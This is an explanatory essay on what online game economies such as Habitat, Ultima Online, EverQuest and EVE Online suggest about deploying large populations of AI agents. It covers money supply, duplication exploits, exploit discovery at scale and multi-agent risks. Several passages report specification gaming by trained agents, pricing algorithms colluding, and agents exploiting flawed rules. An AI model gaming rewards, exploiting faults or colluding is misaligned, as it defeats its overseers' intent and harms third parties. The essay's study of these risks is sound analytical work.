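# What online game worlds reveal about deploying adaptive agents among millions of humans

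## What online game worlds are and why they are compared with AI deployment

An online world, or massively multiplayer online game (MMO), is a game that thousands or millions of players share and that keeps running when any one of them logs off. Characters keep their skills and belongings for years, and a player who comes back after a week may find that rivals have taken a territory or that the price of iron has doubled. The genre includes *World of Warcraft*, a fantasy game, and *EVE Online*, a space game that opened in 2003 and has about a quarter of a million monthly players, according to Tom's Hardware. EVE's Icelandic studio, Fenris Creations, was called CCP Games until 2026, according to PC Gamer.

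Most companies that run these worlds keep many separate copies of the same world, which players call servers or shards. Players on different shards never meet, and each shard has its own prices. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) points out that EVE's players instead share a single universe. A company with many shards can change a rule on one and compare that shard with the others, but EVE's operator has no other shard to compare with.

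Players also trade. In EVE, some mine ore from asteroids, some build ships from it, and some do little except haul other people's cargo. Players make nearly everything in the game and combat keeps destroying it, so there is always demand for more. In *The F-Words Of MMOs*, Ludgate (2011) credits this cycle for much of the strength of EVE's economy. In *World of Warcraft* at that time, by contrast, the best equipment permanently belonged to whoever picked it up, so players had to win it for themselves and had less reason to trade.

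The operator of a game world sees the logs and can rewrite rules, ban accounts and reverse transactions. Unlike a central bank, it can also change how much of a mineral a rock contains. Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?* describes how EVE's developers seeded a new asteroid belt with far too much zydrine, a mineral that is usually rare, and its price fell over six months to half its normal level. The developers then reduced the amount of zydrine that players could refine from other compounds, while players stockpiled the mineral, and the price levelled out.

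The comparison with AI rests on Google DeepMind's forecast that millions of AI agents, built by different organisations, will soon negotiate and transact with one another. Most safety evaluations still examine one model at a time. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind and its partners offered researchers up to $10 million to study how such populations behave. For now, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, most groups of agents are teams that work for a single owner, and mixed populations are only starting to appear. Researchers therefore have little direct evidence to study. But game operators have spent decades watching large numbers of people and automated accounts, with different owners and conflicting goals, adapt to each other inside one economy. This similarity is part of the reason Google DeepMind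 has formed a research partnership around EVE.

### Faucets, drains and the money supply

Game designers call a rule that creates currency a faucet and a rule that destroys it a drain. A bounty for killing a monster is a faucet. A repair fee is a drain, and so is a purchase from a shopkeeper whom the game itself controls. A payment from one player to another is neither, because it only moves money around. If M(t) is the stock of money at the start of day t, F is what the faucets create that day and D is what the drains destroy, then

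M(t+1) = M(t) + F − D

If a world has 10,000 players who each earn 100 gold a day from faucets and lose 90 to drains, F is 1,000,000, D is 900,000, and the stock grows by 100,000 a day. Suppose 500 bots, which are accounts run by software, then join. Because they never sleep, each earns 1,000 gold a day, and they spend nothing. F rises to 1,500,000, D stays the same, and the stock grows by 600,000 a day. Bots make up less than 5% of the accounts, but they create a third of the new gold and make the stock grow six times as fast. If the world started with 50 million gold, the stock would double in 83 days instead of 500.

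The operator is better off finding the bots than raising the drains. To get back to the old rate of growth, the operator would have to destroy another 500,000 gold a day, and all of it would come from human players because the bots spend nothing. Each player would pay 140 gold a day while earning 100.

The example is simplified, because few bot owners hoard gold for its own sake. Many practise gold farming, which means producing game currency to sell to other players for real money. The sale is a transfer that leaves M unchanged, but the buyer wants to spend the gold, so part of it eventually reaches the drains. Ludgate calls gold farming "the ultimate faucet" because the buyer pays for the hours another person spent collecting gold.

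Real figures are messier, even for a company with access to its own world's records. At the end of November 2025, EVE players held 2,614.5 trillion ISK, the game's currency, which was 5.5%, or roughly 136 trillion, more than a month earlier. The Nosy Gamer (2025), a blogger who follows EVE's economy, got the total from a data file that the operator publishes with its monthly report. The chart in the report gave 2,379.4 trillion and wrongly implied that the money supply had shrunk by 4%. A month before, EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2025) had warned that its faucet chart and its money chart drew on two sources that disagreed.

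EVE's published money supply figure covers only active accounts, so it changes when players quit or return, and also when staff intervene. The published series therefore needs an extra term to account for these changes, which the blogger tracks as the "Active ISK Delta". In *Changes Are Coming To EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report* (2025), the same writer notes that the three largest removals of ISK through this term in nine years all fell in July, in 2023, 2024 and 2025. If an account stops counting as active after 30 days, players leaving after a summer expansion could explain the pattern. But a member of the players' elected council has since put the figure at 90 days. In that case the July falls would reflect departures in April, for which the blogger has no explanation.

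More money does not always mean higher prices, either. According to EVE Online's *Monthly Economic Report* (2026) for February, mineral prices had fallen by about 52% in a year, ship prices by 21% and ship module prices by 13%. Economists write the relation as MV = PQ, where M is the amount of money, V the speed at which it changes hands, P the price level and Q the quantity of goods sold. Prices can fall while M rises if Q grows fast enough or V drops. EVE's operator reported that V was falling, and The Nosy Gamer's *EVE Online's Monthly Economic Report For February 2026* (2026) attributes the cheaper ships and modules to more mining. The operator had linked a rise in mining to an expansion that changed the rules.

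Ludgate had made the general point fifteen years earlier. Ore and monsters in a game reappear as fast as players remove them, so new goods enter the game as well as new money, and often faster. Shopkeepers who sell unlimited stock at a fixed price cap what players charge each other for the same goods, and shopkeepers who buy without limit set a minimum. Ludgate concluded that inflation barely affects newcomers and mainly raises the prices of rare items that no shopkeeper sells. If that is right, the damage a bot does depends on what it gathers. A bot that collects currency raises the prices of rare items, while one that mines ore lowers the earnings of human miners.

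### People, scripts and AI systems

An adaptive agent is any participant that changes its behaviour in response to results, as people do all the time. A scripted bot doesn't adapt by itself, but when the game's operator learns to recognise its movements, its owner rewrites the script and sends the bot back in. An AI system that learns or reasons can make the correction itself.

The last of these is now real. In October 2026, four of Google's Gemini 4 agents finished *Minecraft*, a building and survival game, by killing its final monster. *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* (Dent, 2026) describes how they told each other about tips, threats and mistakes. They took 27 hours and died 605 times on the easy setting. *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that they wrote 2,783 programs and that the run cost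 an estimated $520. That is about five dollars per agent per hour, far more than a simple script costs to run, though the price will presumably fall.

Most of the evidence from online worlds concerns people and scripts, which limits what it can show about adaptive AI agents. A bot's owner gets tired, worries about losing accounts, and may take days to respond to a rule change, so the evidence on how fast bots adapt partly reflects their owners' working hours. An AI system that repairs its own code would shorten that delay, perhaps to minutes, and few operators have had to deal with such a system on a live server, the copy of a game that paying customers use.

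### How groups of agents fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents by whether the agents' goals coincide and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents that share a goal fail to act together. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules and another on Indian ones, then had both respond to an approaching emergency vehicle. These models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each had learned a sensible convention, but one yielded to the right and the other to the left.

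They use "conflict" to mean any outcome among agents with partly different goals in which someone could be made better off without making anyone else worse off. Overfishing is the standard example, and they cite a benchmark in which language models shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models sustained the resource only 54% of the time.

Collusion is cooperation between parties that the rest of us want to compete, and it is usually secret and harmful to a third party. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins over wholesale prices rose by 28% in places where two stations competed. This could have happened without anyone planning it, because an algorithm can learn by trial and error that undercutting a rival isn't profitable.

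When *EverQuest II* opened in 2004, almost every step of making an object required a liquid that only alchemists could produce. Scott Hartsman, who worked on the game, told Ludgate that very small groups came to control the economy of an entire server. The alchemists may have agreed on prices or merely noticed that they could all charge more, and regulators face the same question about the petrol stations.

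Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' goals are at odds with what everyone else wants. If so, evidence from games about players and bot owners who competently pursued their own interests is much more useful than stories of confused beginners.

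### How sealed a game world is

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which AI agents trade. They classify these economies by whether they are built intentionally or emerge as people adopt the technology, and by how permeable they are, meaning how much events inside and outside can affect each other. They think the present course leads to a huge, permeable agent economy that nobody designed, so a crash inside it could spread to the outside world. They also think a perfectly sealed economy would be useless because nothing of value could leave it.

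Online worlds are built deliberately, and their designers choose how easily value can move between the game and the outside economy. *Entropia Universe* fixed its currency at ten to the US dollar, and the company behind *Second Life* managed the supply of its currency to hold the dollar rate steady. EVE is officially almost sealed, since its currency, ISK, has no approved value outside the game. But the operator sells a token called PLEX for real money, and players resell it to each other for ISK, which lets outside wealth in. Wealth also leaves through real-money trading, the exchange of game goods for cash without the operator's permission. The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026) covers a recent offender who had hosted broadcasts of the operator's convention and received an award.

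Game worlds are more permeable than their rules suggest because permeability results from what everyone does and no single party controls it, as Tomašev and colleagues note of agent economies. Harm also spreads outside the game. Hartsman described gold sellers who stole their customers' card numbers, or used them to register new accounts, and said that game companies paid large sums in fines to the card networks as a result.

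### What carries over

When EVE's operator hired the economist Eyjólfur Guðmundsson in 2007, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, raised two objections to learning from virtual worlds. He said that interesting results are hard to interpret because each world runs only once, with no control group, and that people play for fun but work to earn a living. Guðmundsson replied that economists had learned from laboratory simulations of electricity markets with around $50 at stake, while EVE's players traded billions of ISK a day. His reply answers the second objection better than the first, because the laboratory studies were controlled experiments.

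Four features of game worlds affect how well their lessons apply to AI deployment. The first is that an operator can in principle log every trade and every kill. Tomašev and colleagues warn that there may be nobody who sees all the activity in an economy of AI agents with many owners. What game operators catch is therefore roughly an upper limit on what an overseer with less information would catch, and it is safer to generalize from their failures than from their successes. Operators don't always have the better view, though. Players who make deals on an outside voice channel leave no trace in the game's records, and a regulator can demand bank statements, which a game company can't.

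Events in a game are also reversible. The operator can confiscate gold, return stolen goods or restore the database to the previous day, and players lose some hours of play. This is why game worlds have accumulated so many disasters to study, and why a quick recovery in one is weak evidence that a payment system or a power grid would recover as quickly. Players know that events can be reversed, and probably take more risks than they would with their savings.

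Game accounts closely resemble AI agents in being easy to multiply. A player who loses one account can open another, so a ban is a mild punishment, and one person can run hundreds of characters. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can copy an AI system at will and spread its training cost over millions of instances. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a single actor could invent many identities to claim an unfair share, and they suggest requiring proof that a real and unique person is behind certain accounts. Game operators have faced this problem for as long as bots have been profitable.

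Finally, players are volunteers. Someone who dislikes what bots have done to a game can quit, and the risk of losing customers gives the operator a reason to act. A tenant whose landlord negotiates through an AI agent can't quit in the same way. The players are also an unusual sample: in 2006 the average EVE user was a 27-year-old man. Yet gold farmers and bot owners are motivated by money, so Cowen's second objection hardly applies to them. Their conduct is a better guide to what commercial AI agents will do than that of other players.

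## Exploits in the first online worlds, 1985 to 1999

Players searched online worlds for flaws long before anyone could earn a living from it. An early and well-documented case comes from *Habitat*, which Lucasfilm Games began building in 1985 for an online service for owners of the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. Players dialled in by telephone and steered cartoon figures called avatars around a world of about 20,000 connected scenes, where they could chat, shop, get married or steal each other's belongings. In *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat*, Morningstar and Farmer (1990) describe what they learned from building and running it. Their specification called for 20,000 players, but they were already overwhelmed by about 50 players, all insiders who made allowances for the game's faults.

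Much of the trouble arose because the builders misjudged what people would do. They planned for a typical player and spent weeks making an island for a treasure hunt that they expected to last for days. One player worked out the key clue in 15 minutes and had the treasure within eight hours, which ended the hunt before many of the others had managed to join in.

### Habitat's vending machines

Every new avatar got 2,000 tokens, the game's currency, plus another 100 for each day its owner logged in. Vending machines created goods out of nothing and sold them, and pawn machines bought goods back. The builders gave each vending machine its own prices to give shoppers a reason to look around. On two machines, they accidentally priced an item below what the pawn machines paid for it. A doll cost 75 tokens and pawned for 100, and a crystal ball cost 18,000 and pawned for 30,000.

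A few players noticed, and one night they spent all their money on dolls, carried them across town, pawned them and went back for more, until they could afford a crystal ball. Each crystal ball made a profit of 12,000 tokens, as much as a player received for 120 days of logging in. A player who started with 2,000 tokens and always bought as many as possible would have 19,725 tokens after eight trips with dolls and 451,725 after seven more with crystal balls. In practice, the amount an avatar could carry presumably limited the players, since they bought boxes to carry the goods and spent hours on the trips.

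By morning at least three avatars had hundreds of thousands of tokens each, and the money supply had grown fivefold. The builders learned this from a daily database report. They suspected a software fault and were puzzled that nobody had reported one. They could see who had the money but not where it had come from, so they wrote to the two richest players to ask. The players replied that they had got it "fair and square" and refused to explain. They told the builders only after some pleading, and the builders then corrected the prices. The builders seem to have let the newly rich players keep the money, which the players spent on treasure hunts for everyone else.

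The price of playing Habitat may explain who carried out the doll scheme. Farmer (1988) notes in *Habitat Anecdotes* that testers paid eight cents a minute, so five hours of carrying dolls would have cost $24. But about a quarter of the testers worked for the online service and had free accounts or free hours. Farmer found that people with free accounts won nearly all the long contests, and he gives the doll scheme as another example of how they used their time. Automated players have the same advantage, since their hours cost little.

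Another mistake was harder to correct. A vending machine in a dungeon sold 1,000-token wands that teleported their target to a distant landmark. The wands had unlimited uses, and soon everyone had one. Thieves wandered about invisibly, waited for someone to put down a possession, then teleported the owner away and took it. Farmer limited the number of times each wand would work, which angered players who had been using them to rescue people who were lost.

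Morningstar and Farmer had also expected some players to tamper with the software. Part of the game ran on each player's own computer, so their rule was that the central computer should never rely on data from a player's machine. They broke the rule in a few places where this saved a lot of work and cheating seemed harmless. Players then took apart about 100 kilobytes of dense machine code and cheated in exactly those places.

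"Detailed central planning is impossible; don't even try," Morningstar and Farmer concluded. They argued that designers lose control of a system once it contains independent decision-makers, and that a crowd of people is the worst case. The more people they involved in an event, the less they controlled it. They did better when they watched what players were already doing and built things to support it. A few hundred testers are weak evidence for such a general rule, and Morningstar and Farmer limited it themselves. They wanted players to have a great deal of say over life inside the world, but no access to the underlying code and data. The doll prices were part of that data, so someone in charge had to correct them.

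### Ultima Online's closed economy

*Ultima Online*, a medieval fantasy world that Origin Systems opened in September 1997, presented the same problems on a much larger scale. Its lead designer, Raph Koster, recalls in *Did players destroy the UO ecology?* that the game was forecast to sell about 30,000 copies over its whole life, but 50,000 people signed up just to test it. Maher (2024), in *The Rise of POMG, Part 4*, puts sales at 100,000 within three months and quotes Farmer's complaint that Origin was making the mistakes that first-time builders always make.

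Origin's designers knew that inflation had plagued similar games, and they planned an economy that would not inflate. *The In-game Economics of Ultima Online* (Simpson, 1999), a study from inside the company, describes the design. Every object consisted of basic resources, so a sword might contain two units of metal, and a rabbit two of fur and one of meat. The server kept a bank of unused resources. Making a sword took two units of metal out of the bank, and they went back in when the sword broke, so the total stayed the same unless the designers changed it.

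If B(t) is the amount of wool in the bank at the start of day t, S is what the server withdraws that day and R is what returns, then

B(t+1) = B(t) − S + R

Suppose the bank holds 1,000,000 units. Each day the server uses 100,000 to create sheep, and 90,000 come back as old clothes wear out. Players keep the other 10,000 in their houses, so the bank is empty after 100 days. Doubling the starting amount would only delay this by another 100 days.

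Players hoarded items, and one had more than ten thousand identical shirts. Origin added resources to the bank several times, and each time the resources ended up in players' houses. When the bank was empty, the server could not create new monsters or the treasure they carried, so the world became dull and players complained.

Origin had planned for the same resources to support a whole ecology. In *UO's resource system, part 2*, Koster describes a food chain in which rabbits ate grass and wolves ate rabbits. If players killed the rabbits, the wolves would hunt deer, and a dragon that usually ate the deer might attack a village. Animals grew stronger by fighting, as players did, and in early tests some rabbits that players had let escape came back and killed packs of wolves. Origin dropped most of this before the launch. According to Koster, the servers couldn't handle so many animals constantly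 searching for food, and some of his colleagues thought the system was a waste of effort.

Richard Garriott, who created the *Ultima* series, blames the hunters for the loss of the animals. In an interview quoted in GameBanshee's *War Stories*, he compares the players to a swarm of ants that killed creatures faster than the team could replace them. Koster disagrees. He says players did kill the sheep, but the bank had no wool left for new ones because players kept the shirts they made from it. Simpson, writing within two years of the launch, also blames hoarding. This explanation fits the design better, because in a closed loop the server can replace a dead sheep once its wool has rotted. If hoarding was the real problem, limiting hunting would have done little good, and the remedy needed to address the stored shirts instead.

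### Shirts that nobody wanted

Tailors made so many shirts because characters in the game improved their skills by using them, whether or not anyone wanted the product. Koster recalls in *The evolution of UO's economy* that every crafter immediately began losing money because they "gladly traded gold for skill points". In his view this made no economic sense, since all they got was the satisfaction of a label next to their names.

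The game's computer-run shopkeepers could not buy everything players made. They were programmed to act like businesses, so they lowered their offers for any goods that piled up, eventually to zero. To help beginners, Origin also had the shops sell materials cheaply and pay a premium for finished goods, which soon left the shops with heaps of clothes and no cash. When the shops stopped buying, players reported it as a bug. Koster explains in *Economies in a virtual setting* that people accept losing money on a bad product in real life but expect to be paid for work in a game.

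Origin first tried to earn the shops some money by giving them a special suit of blue armour to sell. Players who made armour protested that this was unfair competition. Origin then gave in and let the shops create gold to buy unwanted goods. It capped the purchases at around ten an hour because some players were already using macros, programs that replay mouse clicks, to sew for them. A rule meant to reward practice had led to a new source of gold, though Simpson thought the extra inflation was small.

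Players also used rules in ways that nobody at Origin had considered. About six months after the launch, the company let them hire vendors, automated sellers attached to a player's house. Nobody could rob a vendor, and its fee depended on the materials in its stock, not on the asking price. Players therefore used vendors as cheap safes, filling them with valuables and setting prices that no one would pay. Tents with vendors attached spread across the countryside. Origin responded by tying the fee to the asking price, though players could still set any price.

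Only shops sold reagents, the ingredients for magic spells. One group of players bought up every shop's stock, stored it securely and divided it among its members. Employees of a rival games company were among the first to try this. Simpson considers it the kind of event designers hope for, but most players wanted Origin to stop it.

Origin eventually abandoned the closed loop. The server instead created resources from nothing at a fairly constant rate and destroyed whatever wore out, with neither flow depending on the other. According to Koster, Simpson's paper made "faucet-drain economy" a common term among game designers. Gold then held steady at about 200 to the dollar for years. Koster partly credits the game's "jerks", who took other players' wealth and were already so rich that they let much of it decay. A later expansion stopped much of this and also made gold easier to collect, and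 gold fell to about a hundredth of its former value. Because both changes came at once, nobody can say how much each contributed.

### Copied gold

In the first months after launch, players found a bug that let them copy gold and reagents at will, which designers call duping. Simpson reports estimates of inflation ranging from hundreds of thousands-fold to millions-fold. Players went back to barter and charity, but the game survived, partly because they needed little that gold could buy. Reagents were the main exception, and players could copy those too. One designer told Simpson that the counterfeiting had "destroyed the 'experiment'", so the team never learned how well its original economy worked. Hoarding and counterfeiting also overlapped on the oldest servers, which is a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from the closed loop.

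The game's popularity probably contributed to some of the duping. After the 50,000 sign-ups, management asked for much bigger servers, and a programmer found a way to spread one map over several machines that mirrored each other's borders. PC Gamer retells a story from Tim Cotten, who was a player in 1997 and later one of the game's developers. He saw two people at a spot where the game always lagged. As both crossed from one side to the other, one dropped a chest while the other picked it up, and each ended up with the same chest and its contents. The spot was presumably one of those borders, where two machines could briefly have different records of who had the chest.

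Getting the money back out was hard. Origin's staff held one auction of red hair dye, and players queued for hours. The staff had to put up barriers and post guards to stop fights. The sale took in a lot of gold but was too much work to repeat.

As a developer, Cotten later tagged the rarest items with a hidden code that exposed copies. He wanted to delete every copy, but managers and customer service staff objected because hundreds or thousands of players on each server had bought theirs in good faith. The longer the copies circulated, the more of these players deletion would hurt. The team banned only the organised dupers, who sold copied goods for gold and the gold for cash, and burned down their in-game houses.

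### Why scale finds exploits

Simpson compared the roughly 100,000 players with the often single programmer who understood the code well enough to repair it. He used the term "Hacker's Law" for his conclusion that players will always find exploits faster than the operator can fix them. The difference in numbers alone explains some of this.

Suppose a flaw is so obscure that any one player has only a small chance p of stumbling on it on a given day. That player misses it with probability 1 − p. If N players search independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one finds it is

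P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each player independently has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a flaw on a given day, the chance that at least one player finds it that day is about 0.1% with 1,000 players, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. The average number of days until someone finds it is 1 divided by that daily chance, which comes to nearly three years with 1,000 players, ten or eleven days with 100,000, and about a day and a half with a million.

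Tests before a launch are therefore a weak guarantee. Over D days the exponent becomes N × D. Four hundred testers, about as many as Habitat had in its pilot, would have a 14% chance of finding this flaw if they all played every day for a year. A hundred thousand customers have the same chance after a day and a half. And a large program has many flaws. If there are 100 of this kind, 100,000 players will find nine or ten of them on the first day. (Habitat's doll prices must have been far easier to spot, since a few hundred people were enough.)

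Other players then copy whoever found the flaw. Simpson counted almost 8,000 web pages about Ultima Online, most of them by fans, and Origin's developers sometimes consulted them because they were more up to date than the company's own documents. He wrote that news of an exploit reached every subscriber within hours. A larger population finds a flaw much sooner, and news of it takes hardly any longer to spread. If the number of people who know doubles every hour, it grows from one to 100,000 in about 17 hours and reaches a million about three hours later.

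Players who find an exploit don't always share it. The Habitat players kept theirs secret until the builders pleaded with them, and someone who can duplicate gold profits more without 100,000 competitors. But some exploits do damage even if no one copies them, as the doll exploit did.

The weakest assumption is that players' chances of finding a flaw are independent. Players read the same guides and have similar habits, so they tend to look in the same places and miss the same things. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a flaw is fairly easy to find, with p equal to one in 10,000, and a 99% chance that finding it requires something no player would ever think of. The average p is still one in a million, but the probability that a million players find the flaw falls from 63% to about 1%, because either they all have a chance or none do. Copies of a single AI system would be an extreme case, since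 they share their training and probably their blind spots. A million copies might search less widely than a thousand people, but if one copy could find a flaw, the others could too.

Players can also do better than the formula predicts, because they share what they notice and search deliberately when the prize is large enough. By the time of Simpson's paper, one Ultima Online character had sold for $2,000 on eBay, so people had a reason to look for flaws they would never have found by accident.

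### Broken code and badly chosen rewards

A player who copies a chest makes the server break its own rules, since a trade should leave the number of chests unchanged. A programmer can recognise the fault without knowing anything about the players, and honest players lose nothing when it is fixed. The tailors broke no rule. They sewed because the game rewarded sewing with skill, and the code worked as written. Debugging would not have revealed the problem, and the obvious fixes meant taking away something players had come to expect. AI researchers call this second pattern specification gaming, in which an agent does what its instructions literally reward but defeats their purpose. Trained agents have since exploited both software faults and poorly specified rewards in games, and EVE Online's players later profited from a badly designed reward for faction warfare.

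Penalties can backfire in the same way. Ultima Online let players kill each other, and Origin turned a character's name red after five murders so that others would shun its owner. Some players were proud of the red name. Maher quotes Koster as saying that the public lists of wanted murderers became "a high-score table for player killers". In a comment on Maher's article, Koster recalls that about half the players never killed anyone, and that some 3 to 5% behaved badly enough to drive others away. A penalty that deters most people may do little good if the few who enjoy it cause most of the harm.

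The doll trade is harder to classify because nobody tampered with anything, and every machine charged and paid the price in its database. The builders had entered two prices that made no sense together, a bug that Morningstar and Farmer say the players "interpreted as a feature". An AI agent with orders never to interfere with software could have made the same trades without disobeying. To refuse, it would have had to ask whether the builders had intended those prices.

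Habitat's players didn't think it mattered much whether the traders had cheated. Farmer at first thought they had, and that they should have filed a bug report. The man behind the scheme later ran for sheriff of the game's main town. At the public debate, Farmer had his avatar appear just long enough to ask why anyone should vote for a candidate who had raised his campaign funds so unusually. The question started a round of mud-slinging, but the candidate won by a landslide.

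## Game worlds as laboratories for economics and epidemics, 2001 to 2012

The builders of Habitat and Ultima Online studied their players to keep their worlds working, while the economists who came later hoped to learn about people in general. Edward Castronova, then at California State University, Fullerton, drew many of them in with a paper on *EverQuest*, a fantasy game that a Sony company had launched in 1999. According to Slate, nearly 16,000 people downloaded the paper in a year, making it the most popular in the history of the leading online archive for economics.

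### What an hour in EverQuest was worth

In *Virtual Worlds*, Castronova (2001) treated Norrath, the setting of the online game EverQuest, as a country. It had about 400,000 subscribers, with about 60,000 online at any moment. Sony considered it theft to sell game goods for dollars and had pressed eBay and Yahoo to close such auctions, but the trade continued. Castronova recorded 616 auctions of platinum pieces, the game's currency, and 651 auctions of characters. He also posted a questionnaire on his website, announced it on two fan message boards, and received 3,619 replies in about 48 hours.

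Castronova recruited EverQuest players for his survey through fan boards, whose readers play more than most. He therefore counted the characters on the servers and gave more weight to answers about low-level ones, but this hardly changed the results. The weighting could not correct for differences between enthusiasts and casual players at the same level. The typical respondent was a single American man in his twenties with a full-time job. A fifth of respondents agreed that they lived in Norrath, the game's world, and merely travelled outside it, and nearly a third of the adults spent more hours there than at work.

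A platinum piece sold for 1.07 cents on average. Castronova compared the wealth of 7,397 characters with the hours their owners had spent on them, and found that each extra hour was associated with 319 more platinum pieces, worth $3.42. He estimated national output from the character auctions instead. Each level added about $13 to a character's price, and the survey implied that players together created about $15,000 of such value an hour, or about $135 million a year. That was $2,266 per person, roughly the same as in Russia.

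His two estimates disagree. If 60,000 players create $15,000 an hour, each creates 25 cents, less than a tenth of $3.42. At $3.42 an hour, annual output would have been about $1.8 billion. Castronova thought the auctions undervalued characters, because a buyer gets a face, a name and a reputation that someone else chose. But the wage is probably too high, since it is based on players' guesses about what their equipment was worth and is accurate only if someone would pay dollars for all of it. On the day he checked one auction site, it handled about $13,000 of sales, while Norrath's players would have produced about $5 million at that wage.

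The comparison with Russia also depends on dividing output by the number of people online, as if each were a full-time resident. Divided among all subscribers, output comes to about $340 per person.

His findings on prices are more reliable because they don't depend on dollar values. He tracked 29 goods using old price reports on a fan site. On average, they cost 29% less in the third quarter of 2001 than in the last quarter of 2000. Prices of goods from the game's two recent expansions fell 59%. Nothing in EverQuest wore out, so a new kind of sword was scarce and expensive only until enough players had one. Its price then fell to what the computer-run shopkeepers would pay.

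Castronova also asked why people paid for a world in which they had to work for everything. Some older online spaces let users build without limit for free, and most of these had closed or survived on private contributions. He concluded that people enjoy scarcity because it makes achievement possible. Economists normally assume that removing a constraint never makes anyone worse off, so players may want something quite different from what shoppers want, even if they respond to prices in the same way.

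### Forty copies of one world

Sony ran EverQuest on 40 servers with the same map, monsters and quests, and only slightly different rules. *On the Research Value of Large Games* (Castronova, 2005) used this to argue for a new kind of social science. Historians can't rerun the twentieth century to see whether the television industry would settle in Los Angeles again, but EverQuest had, in effect, run the same history 40 times. Castronova compared such games to physicists' supercolliders, because a game's builders can vary almost everything except human nature.

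His main example was the location of the market. In 2001, sellers announced their goods in a chat channel that reached only their own zone of the map, and buyer and seller had to stand near each other to trade. Everyone therefore gained from meeting in one zone, and which zone it was mattered less. Game theorists call this a coordination game. In the simplest version, two players each choose X or Y:

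- If both choose X, player 1 gets M and player 2 gets M + 1.
- If both choose Y, player 1 gets M + 1 and player 2 gets M.
- If they choose differently, both get nothing.

Suppose M is 10. Player 1 would rather meet at Y, but if she expects player 2 to choose X, she should also choose X and get 10 instead of nothing. Either choice is stable once both players expect it. If markets work like this, each server should settle on one zone, and different servers may settle on different zones.

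Castronova had asked in his 2001 survey where players would go to sell an uncommon item quickly at a fair price. On most servers, more than 80% of respondents named the same zone. Many found the question stupid. A typical answer was "EC Tunnel – duh", meaning a tunnel in the East Commons zone, while players on other servers were just as sure that everyone went to Greater Faydark. His list of servers gives these totals:

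| Main market | Servers opened by March 1999 | Later servers without transfers | Later servers that took players from older ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Commons | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Greater Faydark | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| North Freeport | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Castronova concluded that some markets began where they did by accident and stayed there through coordination. But East Commons became the main market on 14 of the 16 oldest servers and only 13 of the 24 later ones. If a server's opening date made no difference, East Commons would have a lead at least that large on the older servers only about 3% of the time. Something else had probably changed, and Castronova wondered whether changes to the game had made the other zones more convenient.

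The servers in the last column are better evidence. Seven times, the company opened a new server and let players from crowded ones move their characters there. Players on all the old servers traded in East Commons, but players on only three of the seven new ones did, a smaller share than among the other late servers. The migrants evidently didn't carry over their old choice of marketplace, although seven servers is a small sample.

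His argument about danger is less convincing. On two servers where players could freely kill each other, only 69% agreed on the market, and he suggests this is because crowds are risky where anyone can attack them. But on two other such servers in his table, 89% and 93% agreed.

About a year after the survey, the company opened the Bazaar, a purpose-built market with banks and automated selling, and the old markets emptied on every server. People will abandon a convention quickly if everyone hears of a better one at the same time. An official site alone isn't enough to draw traders, since nearly all the marketplaces the designers had built into the cities were deserted.

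Castronova's other case was *Dark Age of Camelot*, in which three realms fought for relics kept in castles. A captured relic strengthened a whole realm, while killing an enemy earned points only for the killer. Players mostly ignored the castles and met every night in Emain Macha, an open landscape where enemies were easy to find, even though one realm had to walk much further to get there. All 20 or more servers made the same choice, so it is impossible to tell whether players settled on Emain through coordination or because it was the best place to fight. Castronova had no survey of Camelot and concedes that this is the weaker case. It better illustrates how rewarding individuals can draw effort away from a shared goal, as happened with Ultima Online's tailors.

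The 40 servers partly answer the objection that Tyler Cowen later made about worlds that run only once, but they are a weaker design than an experiment because players chose their servers and nobody deliberately varied one condition. *Virtual Worlds as Petri Dishes* (Castronova et al., 2008) called for researchers to experiment on whole societies in game worlds. Companies could experiment more easily. In 2011 Gabe Newell, the head of the games company Valve, said his staff had changed the dollar prices of items in *Team Fortress 2* without telling players and recorded what they bought (Rempel, 2020, *Macroeconomic Conceptualization in EVE Online*). Other operators ran experiments by accident, as RuneScape's did when it restricted trade between players to stop gold sellers.

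### Money and prices

Castronova's first study relied on surveys and auctions because he had no access to the company's records. A few years later, Sony gave him, the communication scholar Dmitri Williams and several colleagues anonymised logs of *EverQuest II*. USC Annenberg's *How would a massive multiplayer game respond to an economic collapse?* summarises their 2009 findings from 314 million transactions. On one server, prices rose by more than 50% in five months as the population changed and money flowed in. Output on one server was worth $130 to $164 a year per registered user, about the level of Liberia or Burundi. Although the game is different, this is much closer to the $340 per subscriber implied by the earlier study than to $2,266.

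Williams thought the volatility was no reason to dismiss the data, since countries at war and developing countries have had similar swings. He also noted that players probably consume much of what they make, as subsistence farmers do, so a measure based on sales misses part of the output.

The researchers could also compare an established server with a new one. Prices rose as more gold entered the game, but this is far too little evidence that the game could stand in for the American economy in tests of bank bailouts. Popular Science said it "proved" as much. Bailouts work through credit, and game worlds have almost none because lenders can't make anyone repay, so researchers can't use them to study what happens when lending stops. Rempel mentions a player in EVE Online who opened a bank and swindled depositors out of currency worth about $170,000.

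Even the link between money and prices has been hard to replicate. Rempel's undergraduate thesis used EVE's published figures from 2012 to March 2020 and found that a 1% increase in the money supply went with a 1.25% increase in the money value of output and a 0.19% fall in prices. The quantity of goods must therefore have risen by about 1.4%, which Rempel attributes mainly to game expansions that made players more productive. Players also create both currency and goods by playing, so the two may rise together in busy months without either causing the other.

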